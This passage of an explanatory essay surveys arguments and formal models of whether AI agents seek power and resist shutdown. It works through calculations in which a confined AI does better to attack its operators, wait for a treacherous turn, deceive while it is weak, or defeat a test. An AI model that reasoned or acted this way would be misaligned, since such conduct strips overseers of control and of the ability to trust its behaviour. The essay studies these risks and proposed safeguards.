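Here *s* is the agent's current state, and *R* is a reward function, which gives every state a reward. *V\*<sub>R</sub>(s)* is the largest total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, with each step's reward weighted γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is between 0 and 1. 𝔼 is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting *R(s)* leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

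Suppose each reward in the example is a random draw between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent's power after shutdown is then 1/2, the average of one draw. Its power in the corridor is 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent always knows which one it is in and acts optimally. The environment must also have a certain symmetry, meaning that one option offers a copy of everything the other offers once the outcomes are relabelled. Any one of the rooms can serve as a copy of shutdown, since the agent would stay in either state for good.

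The result about shutdown also applies only to an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. If the agent in the example cared only about its next step, it would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for the corridor and, if those rewards were drawn independently, choose each option half the time. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the argument to many agents that do not act optimally, and to any way of deciding that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

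In many environments, staying alive leaves more outcomes reachable than dying does. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

### What happens if shutdown has many outcomes

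Since the theorem counts outcomes, its prediction changes if someone adds outcomes to the shutdown side. In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move around inside Dreamland but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the agent can stay in any of them. There are now twelve outcomes, nine of them in Dreamland, so the agent goes there three times in four.

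Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive answers. If agents would go to Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a clever agent would instead notice that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally, then counting outcomes is a poor way to predict its behaviour, including whether it would avoid shutdown.

This objection does not affect Omohundro's chess robot. The robot cannot play chess in Dreamland or when switched off, so it has the same reason to avoid both. That reason comes from its goal of playing chess and does not depend on the number of outcomes on each side.

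### What an agent with random desires would choose

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He assigns each possible world a number for how well it would satisfy her. He assumes that these numbers all have the same expected value, that each is as likely to be above that value by any given amount as below it, and that each is independent of the others. Sia can also care about how an outcome comes about. For example, she might prefer calculating pi without a break to calculating it after pausing to disempower humanity.

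For a single choice between two acts, he proves that random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. If there are *n* acts and no later choices, Sia picks any given one with a probability of at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is 25 per cent for three acts. This shows no convergence on attacking people, but it is hardly reassuring, because if one of Sia's three options were an attack, she would choose it at least a quarter of the time.

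Gallow finds three biases. The first, which also assumes that Sia's desires follow a bell curve, is towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with many possible results averages many random numbers, so it tends to land near the middle. The utility of an act with one certain result is more often extreme, so that act is more often the best or worst of several.

The second bias is towards Sia keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will choose *a*. Keeping them lets her pick the better of two possible worlds, while changing them leads to only one. If the values of all three worlds come at random from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

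The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow imagines a game that offers Sia a different prize each day and ends when she accepts one. She is very likely to wait on the first day, because she would accept that day's prize only if she preferred it to all the later ones. Likewise, she would choose shutdown only if she preferred it to all three rooms.

None of these biases is simply a bias towards survival. Gallow shows this with a game of Russian roulette. In each round, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. When her desires are drawn from a bell curve, she is much more likely to play in the first round than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to further choices. Gallow also finds no general bias towards acquiring resources,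 developing technology or improving her own mind.

It is also unclear how the three biases would affect people. Other agents constantly force decisions on Sia, so a future without humans might contain fewer choices. The outcome of an attempt to wipe them out would depend on how they responded, which could leave much to chance. Even if random desires made an attack more likely than some other act, it could still be unlikely. Gallow compares this with asking someone to pick a number between one and a billion. People prefer round numbers, so 500,000,000 is a more probable answer than 456,034, but neither is probable.

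### How much more power an agent would want

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney tries to defend what he thinks is right in the convergence argument against Gallow's and Thorstad's criticisms. He defines power by the "lotteries" an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it makes available every lottery the other does, and some more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the situation with more power. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the situation with more power with probability 1, and will also accept some small risk to reach it.

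Survival fits this definition well. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever will happen without it. A surviving agent can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it can also choose others.

Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes, with "a modicum of idealization", that being destroyed and being alive but idle can lead to the same outcomes. Gallow treats them as different worlds, either of which Sia might prefer. They also compare different choices. The agent gives up nothing by surviving in Tarsney's comparison, but it gives up the later rounds in Gallow's game. A boxed AI that resisted its operators would be closer to the second case, since it could lose their cooperation.

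Real options often cannot be ranked this way, because each offers something the other lacks. An example with four possible outcomes illustrates Tarsney's proof of this. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a probability of 1/3 for each of the rest. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first option, which makes it certain to be happy, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Neither option simply gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

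The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most agents that maximise expected utility would have reason to seek this power, unless their prospects were already very good or they had to give up a great deal to pursue it. He thinks convergence might be of fairly little use for prediction in a world where many powers compete and none can hope to dominate. The second premise is therefore more useful for predicting the behaviour of a machine with a real chance of sole control than that of one still confined.

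### Goals that come from training

These results assume that we don't know what an AI wants, but developers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney also does not claim that real AI goals will be close to random.

Thorstad argues that counting rearranged goals reveals little about any actual agent. He gives the example of an old lady whom he could help across the street, which he values at 1, or rob, which he values at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmailing and murdering her are added as options, the great majority of rearrangements favour some crime. But he did not get his values by shuffling numbers, so this doesn't mean that he nearly became a criminal, and the added options don't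 make him more likely to commit a crime. He thinks a superintelligence with imperfect but reasonable training could be just as unlikely to have the harmful versions of its goals.

Training sometimes goes wrong. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also developed the goal of collecting keys, so where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded when it could see few dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head instead of watering the tomatoes. He argues that many of these examples involve very simple systems, that none comes close to the kind of error needed for a catastrophe, and that such errors should become rarer as systems train in a wider range of situations.

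The key collector's goal is a distortion of what its trainers wanted, not a random one. But the agent still has a reason to stay on, because it cannot collect keys while it is off. An agent that had learned to open chests exactly as intended would have the same reason. Better training can therefore make the theorems about "most" goals less applicable without weakening Omohundro's simpler argument. To counter that argument, developers would have to give an AI some other goal that outweighs its reason to survive, such as deferring to operators who want to switch it off. Experiments on actual models would have to show whether they have managed this.

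### From keeping options open to attacking people

An AI with a reason to stay on does not necessarily have a reason to attack anyone. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often run together:

1. Survival, resources and similar things would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.
3. Those agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

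He argues that the case for catastrophe requires the third claim, and that the theorems do not establish it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The objection that an AI might have no such values depends on what the AI's goals are, and the convergence argument was supposed to work without our knowing those goals.

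Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of others, but say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Tarsney points out that one agent can have power without reducing another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not give way.

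A boxed AI and its operators could easily come into conflict over the off switch, since the AI is safe from shutdown only if the operators cannot or will not use the switch. The AI might still protect itself by being too useful to switch off, and a failed attack could leave it with no options. Bostrom's own warning is conditional. In his example, a machine that calculates the digits of pi would attack people once it expected to get more digits by destroying them than by continuing to cooperate. That expectation would depend on its chance of winning, what it would lose if it failed, and what people would let it do if it never attacked.

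## When a confined AI does better to cooperate, wait or attack

An AI with a reason to survive can leave the off switch with its operators or try to take it away. In both the prudential argument for cooperation and the hostile argument, this choice is a calculation, but the results differ. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reduces the calculation to two short formulas. In the paper's model, the AI either keeps cooperating or confronts its operators, which means permanently ending their power over it, for example by disabling the switch.

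### The price of getting rid of the off switch

In Saklakov's model, the AI earns a reward *r* in each time step it is running. It values a reward one step away at γ times the same reward now, where γ is below 1. At every step there is a chance *p* that the operators switch the AI off permanently. Nothing that happens to people affects its reward.

The chance that a cooperative AI is still running after *t* steps is (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>. Adding up its discounted rewards gives the value of cooperating forever:

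$$V_{\text{cooperate}} = r + \gamma(1-p)\,r + \gamma^2(1-p)^2\,r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

If the AI attacks, it pays a one-off cost *C*, which covers things like damage and resources spent on the fight, and it earns no reward in that step. Saklakov assumes that the attack always succeeds. From the next step on, the AI collects *r* forever with no risk of shutdown:

$$V_{\text{attack}} = \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - C$$

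Suppose that *r* is 1, γ is 0.99 and the operators have a 1 per cent chance of switching the AI off at each step. A cooperative AI will run for 100 steps on average, but because it discounts later rewards, cooperating is worth only 50.25 to it. Attacking is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore does better to attack if *C* is below 48.75, which is almost 49 steps' worth of reward.

A less patient AI would accept much smaller losses from an attack. With γ at 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown, Saklakov finds that attacking is worthwhile only if the AI loses less than 3.74 by it. With γ at 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance of shutdown, attacking is a mistake even if the AI loses nothing by it, because cooperating is worth 1.33 and attacking 1. In general, an attack without losses is worthwhile only if γ is greater than 1/(1 + √*p*), which is about 0.91 when *p* is 1 per cent.

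How far ahead an AI looks is therefore one of the main factors in whether it does better to cooperate, wait or attack. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives the example of an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. If it can't take over the world in that time, taking over won't help it get the coffee. Carlsmith considers this a weak point in the classic arguments that AIs will seek power, which often assume that an AI will care about the entire future. Companies want AIs that can work towards goals a year away, but that only gives them a reason to build AIs that care about the next year or so.

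Saklakov concludes that a capable and far-sighted AI will attack by default unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it, but his formulas support a more conditional claim. He relies on the theorem by Turner and colleagues to argue that almost any reward function makes an attack worthwhile, but that theorem concerns whether agents avoid shutdown, not how much they would give up to avoid it. The AI does better to cooperate in four of the six examples in his table.

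He also proves that an aligned AI never attacks, whatever the chance of shutdown. The proof is short because he represents alignment as an enormous value of *C*, so the AI would lose more than it could gain by harming or disobeying people. That is a reasonable description of friendly goals, but it leaves open how anyone would give an AI such a large *C*.

### If the attack might fail

A confined AI can hardly be sure of winning. The following calculations are not in Saklakov's paper, but they use his formulas and change one assumption at a time.

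Suppose the attack itself takes nothing off the AI's payoff, but the operators switch the AI off for good if the attack fails. In the first example, an attack with a success chance of *q* is worth 99*q*. Cooperating is still worth 50.25, so the AI should attack only if *q* is above about 51 per cent. If the attack also took 10 off the payoff whether or not it worked, that threshold would rise to about 61 per cent.

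The required chance depends heavily on how likely the operators are to use the switch. Throughout the table, γ is 0.99 and the cost is zero. In the last column, the AI would earn twice as much reward per step once free, perhaps because it could use more computers.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Success chance needed to attack | Success chance needed if freedom doubles the reward |
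|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.17 | 9% | 5% |
| 1% | 50.25 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 90.99 | 92% | 46% |
| 0.01% | 99.02 | No chance is high enough | 50% |

In the bottom row, even an AI that was certain to win would not attack if winning left its reward per step unchanged. It would lose one step's reward by attacking, which is more than it expects to lose to the operators.

An AI that expects to be switched off soon will gamble on poor odds, because it has much less to lose than one that expects its operators to leave it running. Operators could reduce the incentive to gamble by promising never to use the switch, but then they could not stop an AI that turned out to be dangerous. It would be better to switch off only AIs that misbehave. A well-behaved AI would then face a low *p* and have a strong reason to go on behaving well. Saklakov's model leaves out this option because it treats *p* as the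 same however the AI behaves.

The last column is more worrying for anyone who relies on confinement. Confinement keeps an AI away from resources, so the AI may expect escape to far more than double its reward. If escape multiplied its reward by 1,000 and the AI faced a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, it would attack even if its chance of success were only about 1 in 2,000.

### Waiting for better odds

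In Saklakov's model, an AI never gains by delaying an attack. Waiting doesn't change what the AI would lose by attacking or how certain it is to succeed, so if an attack is worthwhile, the AI should attack at once. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if the AI became more capable over time.

Suppose, then, that the AI from the first example has a 50 per cent chance of success now but will have a 90 per cent chance after ten steps. It has three plans to compare:

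- Attacking now is worth 0.5 × 99, or 49.5.
- Never attacking is worth 50.25.
- Cooperating for ten steps and then attacking is worth about 82.

The third figure has two parts. The first is the discounted reward the AI expects during the ten steps, about 9.2. The second is the value of the attack, which would be 0.9 × 99, or 89.1, at the time. The AI multiplies this by about 0.82 to get 72.9, because the attack is ten steps away and the operators might switch the AI off first.

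This is the logic behind what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, and it requires no change in the AI's goals. For the first ten steps the AI acts as one with friendly goals would, so observers can infer little from its good behavior about what it will do next. The AI doesn't need to plan the turn from the start, either. If it doesn't foresee that its odds will improve, it will cooperate because that is its best option, and change course when it no longer is.

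The AI would attack before it was certain to succeed. With a 90 per cent chance of success, it would wait another ten steps only if it expected that chance to rise to nearly 99 per cent. A smaller increase wouldn't make up for the risk of being shut down while it waited.

A higher risk of shutdown can remove any reason to wait. If the chance of shutdown were 10 per cent per step, waiting ten steps for better odds would be worth only 34, so the AI would attack straight away with a 50 per cent chance of success. An AI that knows its operators are about to replace it is in roughly this position, so it might act before it is ready.

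*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes how the same motive could arise from ordinary training. Trainers reward an AI when it does what they ask. A clever enough AI might see that it could get the maximum reward by altering the computer memory where the reward is stored. But people would notice and shut it down. It would also need electricity and spare parts indefinitely to keep the reward coming. It would therefore have a reason to leave the memory alone and keep doing what people asked until it had a workable plan for taking control.

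Trainers can even make an AI more patient by accident. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a powerful AI called Alex sometimes deceives its developers to get more reward. The developers catch and penalise some of the deceptions, which teaches Alex to avoid anything they might catch but does not make it honest. After enough rounds they see no misbehaviour, and Alex eventually takes over when it is confident of success. The scenario is hypothetical, but each step follows from rewarding an AI for what its trainers can observe.

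### If the operators expect an attack

So far the operators have appeared only as a probability. Saklakov also considers a game in which they make choices, and each side knows what the other stands to gain. The operators either trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights.

If the AI would lose by attacking, trust can last. The operators want the benefits of its work and have no reason to fear it, and the AI has no reason to betray them. If the AI would lose nothing by attacking, the operators do better to shut it down before it attacks. The AI can work this out too, so it has no reason to hold back. Saklakov proves that no peaceful outcome is stable in this case.

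Even an AI that would rather cooperate might attack if it expected to be attacked. Saklakov describes the game as a security dilemma, in which two sides may fight only because each expects the other to. He keeps the AI's incentive fixed when he solves the game, but mentions that expecting an attack would in effect raise *p*. In the table above, an AI with a 30 per cent chance of success cooperates if it believes the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per step. If nervous operators then raise the chance of shutdown to 10 per cent, attacking becomes its best option, although its strength and goals haven't changed.

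The proof also assumes that the operators know the AI's incentives exactly. Saklakov admits that they would find it very hard to tell whether an incentive was slightly above or slightly below zero, and he suggests treating a gain of less than 5 per cent as insignificant. His game gives the two sides no way to make a deal, and allowing one could change the outcome.

### Why weaker AIs have less motive to attack

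The examples above are all instances of one rule. Let *U*<sub>coop</sub>, *U*<sub>win</sub> and *U*<sub>fail</sub> be the values an AI places on cooperating, on a successful attack and on a failed one. Then it should attack only if its chance of success satisfies

$$q > \frac{U_{\text{coop}} - U_{\text{fail}}}{U_{\text{win}} - U_{\text{fail}}}$$

An AI that is sure to win will attack if it prefers winning to cooperating even slightly. With an even chance of winning, it will attack only if, compared with cooperating, it would gain at least as much by succeeding as it would lose by failing.

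Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applied this to AIs that might be able to threaten humanity but could not be confident of success. Most discussions of the convergent drives had concerned very powerful machines. Shulman argued that a weaker machine is less dangerous both because it is less likely to win and because it has less reason to try. An AI with a 40 per cent chance of defeating humanity might therefore pose less than a 40 per cent risk, because it will not make the attempt if it needs at least a 51 per cent chance of success to make it worthwhile.

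Carlsmith's analysis supports the same conclusion. He thinks the classic arguments depend heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. If it could, almost any goal would give it enough reason to try. Bostrom's paperclip counter, for instance, would gain only a tiny benefit from rechecking its work, which would justify a takeover only if it required almost no effort or risk. Once failure is a real possibility, the AI also has to consider how bad failure would be and how well it could do peacefully.

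The number of routes to power also matters. An AI that could take over in countless ways might get around almost any inhibition its trainers gave it by finding a plan that didn't quite count as lying or killing. Carlsmith suggests that if its only routes involved hacking data centres or lying to people, a fairly crude aversion to those acts might be enough to stop it.

Shulman concluded that people could make AIs safer even if they could not make them reliably friendly. They could build AIs whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and they could make a credible commitment to narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

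### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

A small example shows how much the shape of an AI's goal matters. Suppose its operators will give it 1 unit of steel for paperclips if it cooperates. It would have 100 units if it took over the world and none if it tried and failed.

If every unit is worth the same to the AI, it should attack whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent. If each extra unit is instead worth half as much as the one before, then on a scale where complete satisfaction is 1, the first unit is worth 0.5, the second 0.25, and so on. All 100 units together are worth almost exactly 1, about twice as much as the first unit alone, so this AI should attack only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent.

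A larger offer widens the difference between the two AIs. If the operators offer 4 units, the first AI will attack if its chance of success is above 4 per cent. The second gets a utility of 0.94 from cooperating, so it needs at least a 94 per cent chance of success to attack, because the 4 units already give it nearly everything it could want.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that companies should deliberately train AIs to value resources in this second way. It uses the function

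$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. Every extra $69 or so closes half of the gap that remains between the AI's utility and its maximum of 1. Suppose this AI has an even chance of taking over the universe, and puts only a 51 per cent chance on people paying what they promised. An attack is worth at most 0.5 to it, however much the universe contains. A promise of about $394 is worth slightly more than that, so the AI cooperates. Spread over time, and with future payments discounted at 10 per cent a year, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day.

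If the AI valued each additional dollar equally, its operators would have to offer it more than half the universe, even if they were certain to keep their promise. They would be giving up a great deal, the AI might not believe them, and an AI with half the universe would be well placed to seize the rest.

The AI does not have to be this cautious. Forethought also considers one that is 10,000 times less risk-averse, which makes it almost risk-neutral about bets of around $1,000. Operators could still buy its cooperation for $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Too much caution would also be a problem, because an extremely risk-averse AI might steal $10 when it was 99 per cent sure of getting away with it, rather than work for $394 that it was likely, but less certain, to receive.

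By the thin standard of rationality, an AI that prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe is choosing well for what it values. The preference may seem irrational, but it meets all the usual conditions for maximising expected utility, and Forethought argues that an AI with it would find no inconsistency that might lead it to change its mind.

An AI might still attack out of caution if it thought that controlling the world was the best way to prevent a disaster. Forethought replies that such an AI would care almost as much about reducing the harm from a disaster as about preventing one. In one example, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that a successful takeover would prevent. An attack with an even chance of success cuts that to 10 per cent. If the AI cooperates, the chance of disaster stays at 20 per cent, but there is a 51 per cent chance that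 the AI receives its payment and can use it to offset some of the harm. The chance of a disaster with none of the harm offset is then 9.8 per cent, slightly lower than the 10 per cent from attacking. The example assumes that people are as likely to pay after a disaster as at any other time. If the disaster made payment less likely, the AI could prefer to attack.

### Limits of keeping an AI satisfied

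Redwood Research develops the idea for AIs whose unintended wants are easy to satisfy. It compares these wants to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger rarely makes anyone dangerous in a society that lets people earn their food. Similarly, if an AI wants a high score from its trainers, developers could give it that score whenever they did not catch it undermining them, and would lose little by doing so.

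Suppose developers offer to pay the AI a fraction *f* of what it most wants among the things they could cheaply provide, and the AI believes they will keep their word with probability *b*. Under Redwood Research's rule, the AI will attack only if its chance of success is above roughly *f* × *b*. If *f* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.8, the threshold is about 79 per cent.

The rule fails if the AI distrusts its developers, and a confined AI has good reason to, because they control what it sees and might have planted its memories of past payments. The rule also fails if the AI is very confident, rightly or wrongly, that it would win. Redwood Research notes that current AIs often take on problems too ambitious to finish reliably in one attempt, which may be a sign of overconfidence.

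The rule does not apply to wants that nobody can easily satisfy. If nine-tenths of an AI's motivation came from easily satisfied wants and one-tenth from an ambition to rule, granting the easy wants could leave ambition to determine what the AI does next. But the AI would still be reluctant to lose what it had been granted, so it would be more afraid of getting caught than an AI driven only by ambition.

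Developers also have to find out what an AI wants. Redwood Research describes an attempt to do this by offering Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having hidden preferences of this kind. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it rejected both options. An AI would answer this way if it had nothing to reveal or if it thought its developers would disapprove.

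Giving an AI all the resources it wants does not remove its motive to avoid shutdown. In Saklakov's model, freedom brings no extra reward per step, so the AI has nothing to gain from more resources. It attacks because shutdown would end the rewards it already gets. An AI with modest wants would have the same motive if those wants could be met only while it was running. Operators could weaken that motive by making shutdown less likely, or by continuing to provide what the AI wanted after switching it off. Redwood Research points out that many wants that are cheap to satisfy can be met after shutdown. For example, someone can still make a promised donation or store an AI's files when the AI is no longer in use.

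### When the opportunity might be a test

An AI that sees a way out of its box cannot be sure that the way out is real, because the operators may have left it open to see what the AI would do. Forethought expects AIs still in training to realise that any apparent chance of a takeover might be a test.

Take the first example again, with a free attack that is sure to succeed if the opportunity is real. Suppose the opportunity is a test with probability *s*, and the operators will switch the AI off if it attacks during a test. Attacking is then worth 99 × (1 − *s*). The AI does better to cooperate if *s* is above 49 per cent.

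Less doubt is enough if cooperation is already attractive. With a 0.1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, the AI should cooperate if it thinks the chance of a test, *s*, is above 8 per cent. Much more doubt is necessary if freedom brings a much larger reward. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, *s* has to be above 75 per cent if freedom doubles the AI's reward, and above 99.95 per cent if freedom multiplies it by 1,000.

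Turchin's version of the argument in *Message to Any Future AI* needs far less doubt, because it asks for far less. He addresses it mainly to an unfriendly AI in the early stages of improving itself, which might be inside a simulation that someone is running to see how it treats people. He asks the AI to give three probabilities:

- It is in a simulation: at least 0.5.
- The simulation is testing its behaviour, if it is in one: at least 0.1.
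- The test is mainly about whether it harms its creators, if there is a test: at least 0.1.

Multiplying these gives a 0.5 per cent chance, *s*, that the AI will be switched off if it exterminates humanity. Turchin estimates that preserving people and treating them well would take less than a millionth of an advanced AI's resources. If *V* is the value of everything the AI could achieve and *c* is the share it would spend on people, then sparing them is worth (1 − *c*)*V* and killing them is worth (1 − *s*)*V*. The AI should spare them whenever *s* is greater than *c*, and on Turchin's figures *s* is more than 5,000 times *c*.

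Turchin acknowledges that the three probabilities are guesses, but they could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 without changing the answer. A greater difficulty is that the answer gives an AI a reason to keep people alive but not to leave them in charge. An AI could take over the world, set aside a millionth of its resources for humanity and pass the test Turchin describes. If the testers would also punish it for taking control, passing would mean giving up everything it would have gained from control, which would be worthwhile only with the much larger probabilities from the earlier examples.

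Turchin builds on a 2007 proposal by Rolf Nelson, who publicly promised that if people ever built a friendly superintelligence, it would simulate the unfriendly AIs that might have existed instead and switch off any that destroyed humanity in the simulation. A real unfriendly AI that knew of the promise could not tell whether it was one of the simulated ones. The weak point, according to Turchin, is that the AI might not believe anyone could keep the promise. He suggests that AI developers could make the AI less sure that it was outside a simulation by nesting simulations and choosing the number of levels at random. An AI that broke out of one level would then have to worry that someone was watching from the next.

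Bostrom's related "Hail Mary" proposal doesn't rely on a simulation. As Turchin describes it, designers would give an AI a goal that made it want to follow the lead of other superintelligences that might exist elsewhere in the multiverse. Because the proposal works by choosing the AI's goals, it wouldn't persuade an AI that already had different ones.

Donald Hobson objected to Turchin's argument that an AI might care only about what happens in the real world. If it is in a simulation, nothing it does can affect the number of real paperclips, so it loses nothing when someone switches the simulation off. It should therefore act as if it were in the real world, even if it thinks that is very unlikely. In the formula, the AI counts only the cases with no test, where it loses *c* by sparing people and gains nothing.

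Turchin's best reply is that developers might test an AI in a simulation and release it only if it behaves well. Its behavior in the simulation would then determine whether it ever gets to make real paperclips, so even Hobson's AI would have a reason to pass the test. This version of the argument requires only developers who test their products, not a distant superintelligence. Another reply is that other AIs in the real world might be watching and might refuse to deal with an AI that had betrayed its makers.

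An AI might also object that it can imagine testers who reward ruthlessness instead. Turchin answers that the two possibilities do not cancel out, because an AI that spares people can still kill them later if it finds a reason to, but it cannot undo killing them. That gives the AI a reason to delay, but delay is risky for a boxed AI because the people it spares can switch it off in the meantime.

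A capable AI could dismiss the argument if it became sure enough that its situation was real. It might notice that its world was too detailed for its developers to have simulated, or that its supposed escape had given it powers they would never risk handing over in a test. Turchin replies that a simulation could mislead an AI about its age and abilities, so that a small program on someone's computer believed it spanned a galaxy. An AI that took this possibility seriously could never be certain that its situation was real. But it would also have little idea who was testing it or what they wanted, and the argument works only if the AI thinks its testers are more likely to reward kindness than anything else.

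## Why rational parties might settle instead of fighting

Saklakov's game doesn't let the players make deals. States in a dispute usually can, and most disputes between states never become wars. Fighting destroys some of what both sides want, so each could do better by dividing it peacefully.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that to explain a war between rational leaders, one must show why the two sides did not find a settlement that both preferred. Showing that a leader might expect to gain more from the war than they would lose is not enough. The argument that a rational AI would attack has the same gap. It compares attacking with carrying on as before, and usually leaves out what people might offer the AI in return for peace.

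### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose an AI and humanity both want the same 100 units of computing power, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. On average, war would leave the AI with 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units and humanity with 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives the AI between 50 and 70 units is better for both sides than fighting. If they agree on 60 for the AI and 40 for humanity, each gets 10 more than it could expect from a war.

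The figures are invented for this case, but the model is Fearon's. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>H</sub> be the costs of war to the AI and to humans, as shares of the total. If both sides value every unit equally, they both prefer a peaceful split to war whenever the AI's share *x* satisfies

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_H$$

The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so if fighting costs anything, both sides would do better with some deal than with war. The AI's strength affects only where the range lies. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, the AI would insist on at least 80 units, and humans could keep at most 20.

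Fearon's proof assumes that neither side likes to gamble, which he finds plausible for leaders who want to keep their territory and power. An AI might prefer to gamble. If it places no value on controlling fewer than 90 units, a peaceful share of 70 is worth nothing to it, while a war offers a 60 per cent chance of success. Such an AI would fight, and fighting would be rational by the thin standard. Forethought's AIs, by contrast, are risk-averse, and the more an AI dislikes gambling, the wider the range of deals it will accept.

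The proof also assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because the parties can add payments, link one issue to another, or draw lots. Mafia families, for instance, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. An off switch seems hard to divide, since people either can turn the AI off or can't, but operators could pay the AI to accept the switch or agree to use it only in certain circumstances.

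### Disagreement about who would win

Two sides that are both confident of victory may find no deal that satisfies them. If the AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it will hold out for 70 units. If humans think they have a 60 per cent chance, they will hold out for 50. Together they demand 120 units, but there are only 100. Some overconfidence still leaves room for a deal, because each side would lose 10 units by fighting. In this example, bargaining breaks down only when the two estimates add up to more than 120 per cent.

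Two perfectly rational parties with the same information would agree on each side's odds of winning. Fearon concludes that if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't, and he asks why it doesn't share that information. In his example, the 1904 war between Japan and Russia, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped Russia counter it.

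A boxed AI could be in the same position. If it has found a flaw in its box, it can prove its strength only by describing the flaw, which its operators would then repair. It could claim to know of a flaw without giving details, but an AI that had found none could make the same claim.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to AIs with roughly human-level power and expects unusually large disagreements about who would win. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war, there have been no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from, and developers have little insight into how their systems will pursue a goal. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, because many will assume that an AI can never be more than a docile servant and so see no need to bargain with it. Fearon's explanation excludes such mistakes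 because it assumes that both sides are rational, but even a perfectly rational AI would have to deal with people who make them.

### Promises that a growing AI would break

Even if both sides know everything relevant, they may fail to settle because one of them cannot be trusted to keep the deal. This is called a commitment problem, and a change in the balance of power can cause one.

In the first example, humans can expect 30 units from war. Suppose everyone knows that the AI's chance of winning will soon rise from 60 to 90 per cent. After that, humans can expect at most 20 units from any settlement, so they would do better to fight now. The AI can work this out too, so it has reason to expect an attack.

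The AI would rather give people resources in exchange for not attacking. Whether it can offer enough depends on how much of the future a war would decide. Suppose that 100 units of resources become available every year, that a single war would decide who gets them from then on, and that the AI's chance of winning rises after the first year.

If only two years matter, fighting immediately is worth 70 units to humans, which is 40 per cent of 200, minus the 10 they would lose by fighting. The AI can prevent a war by handing over 75 units in the first year and offering less in the second.

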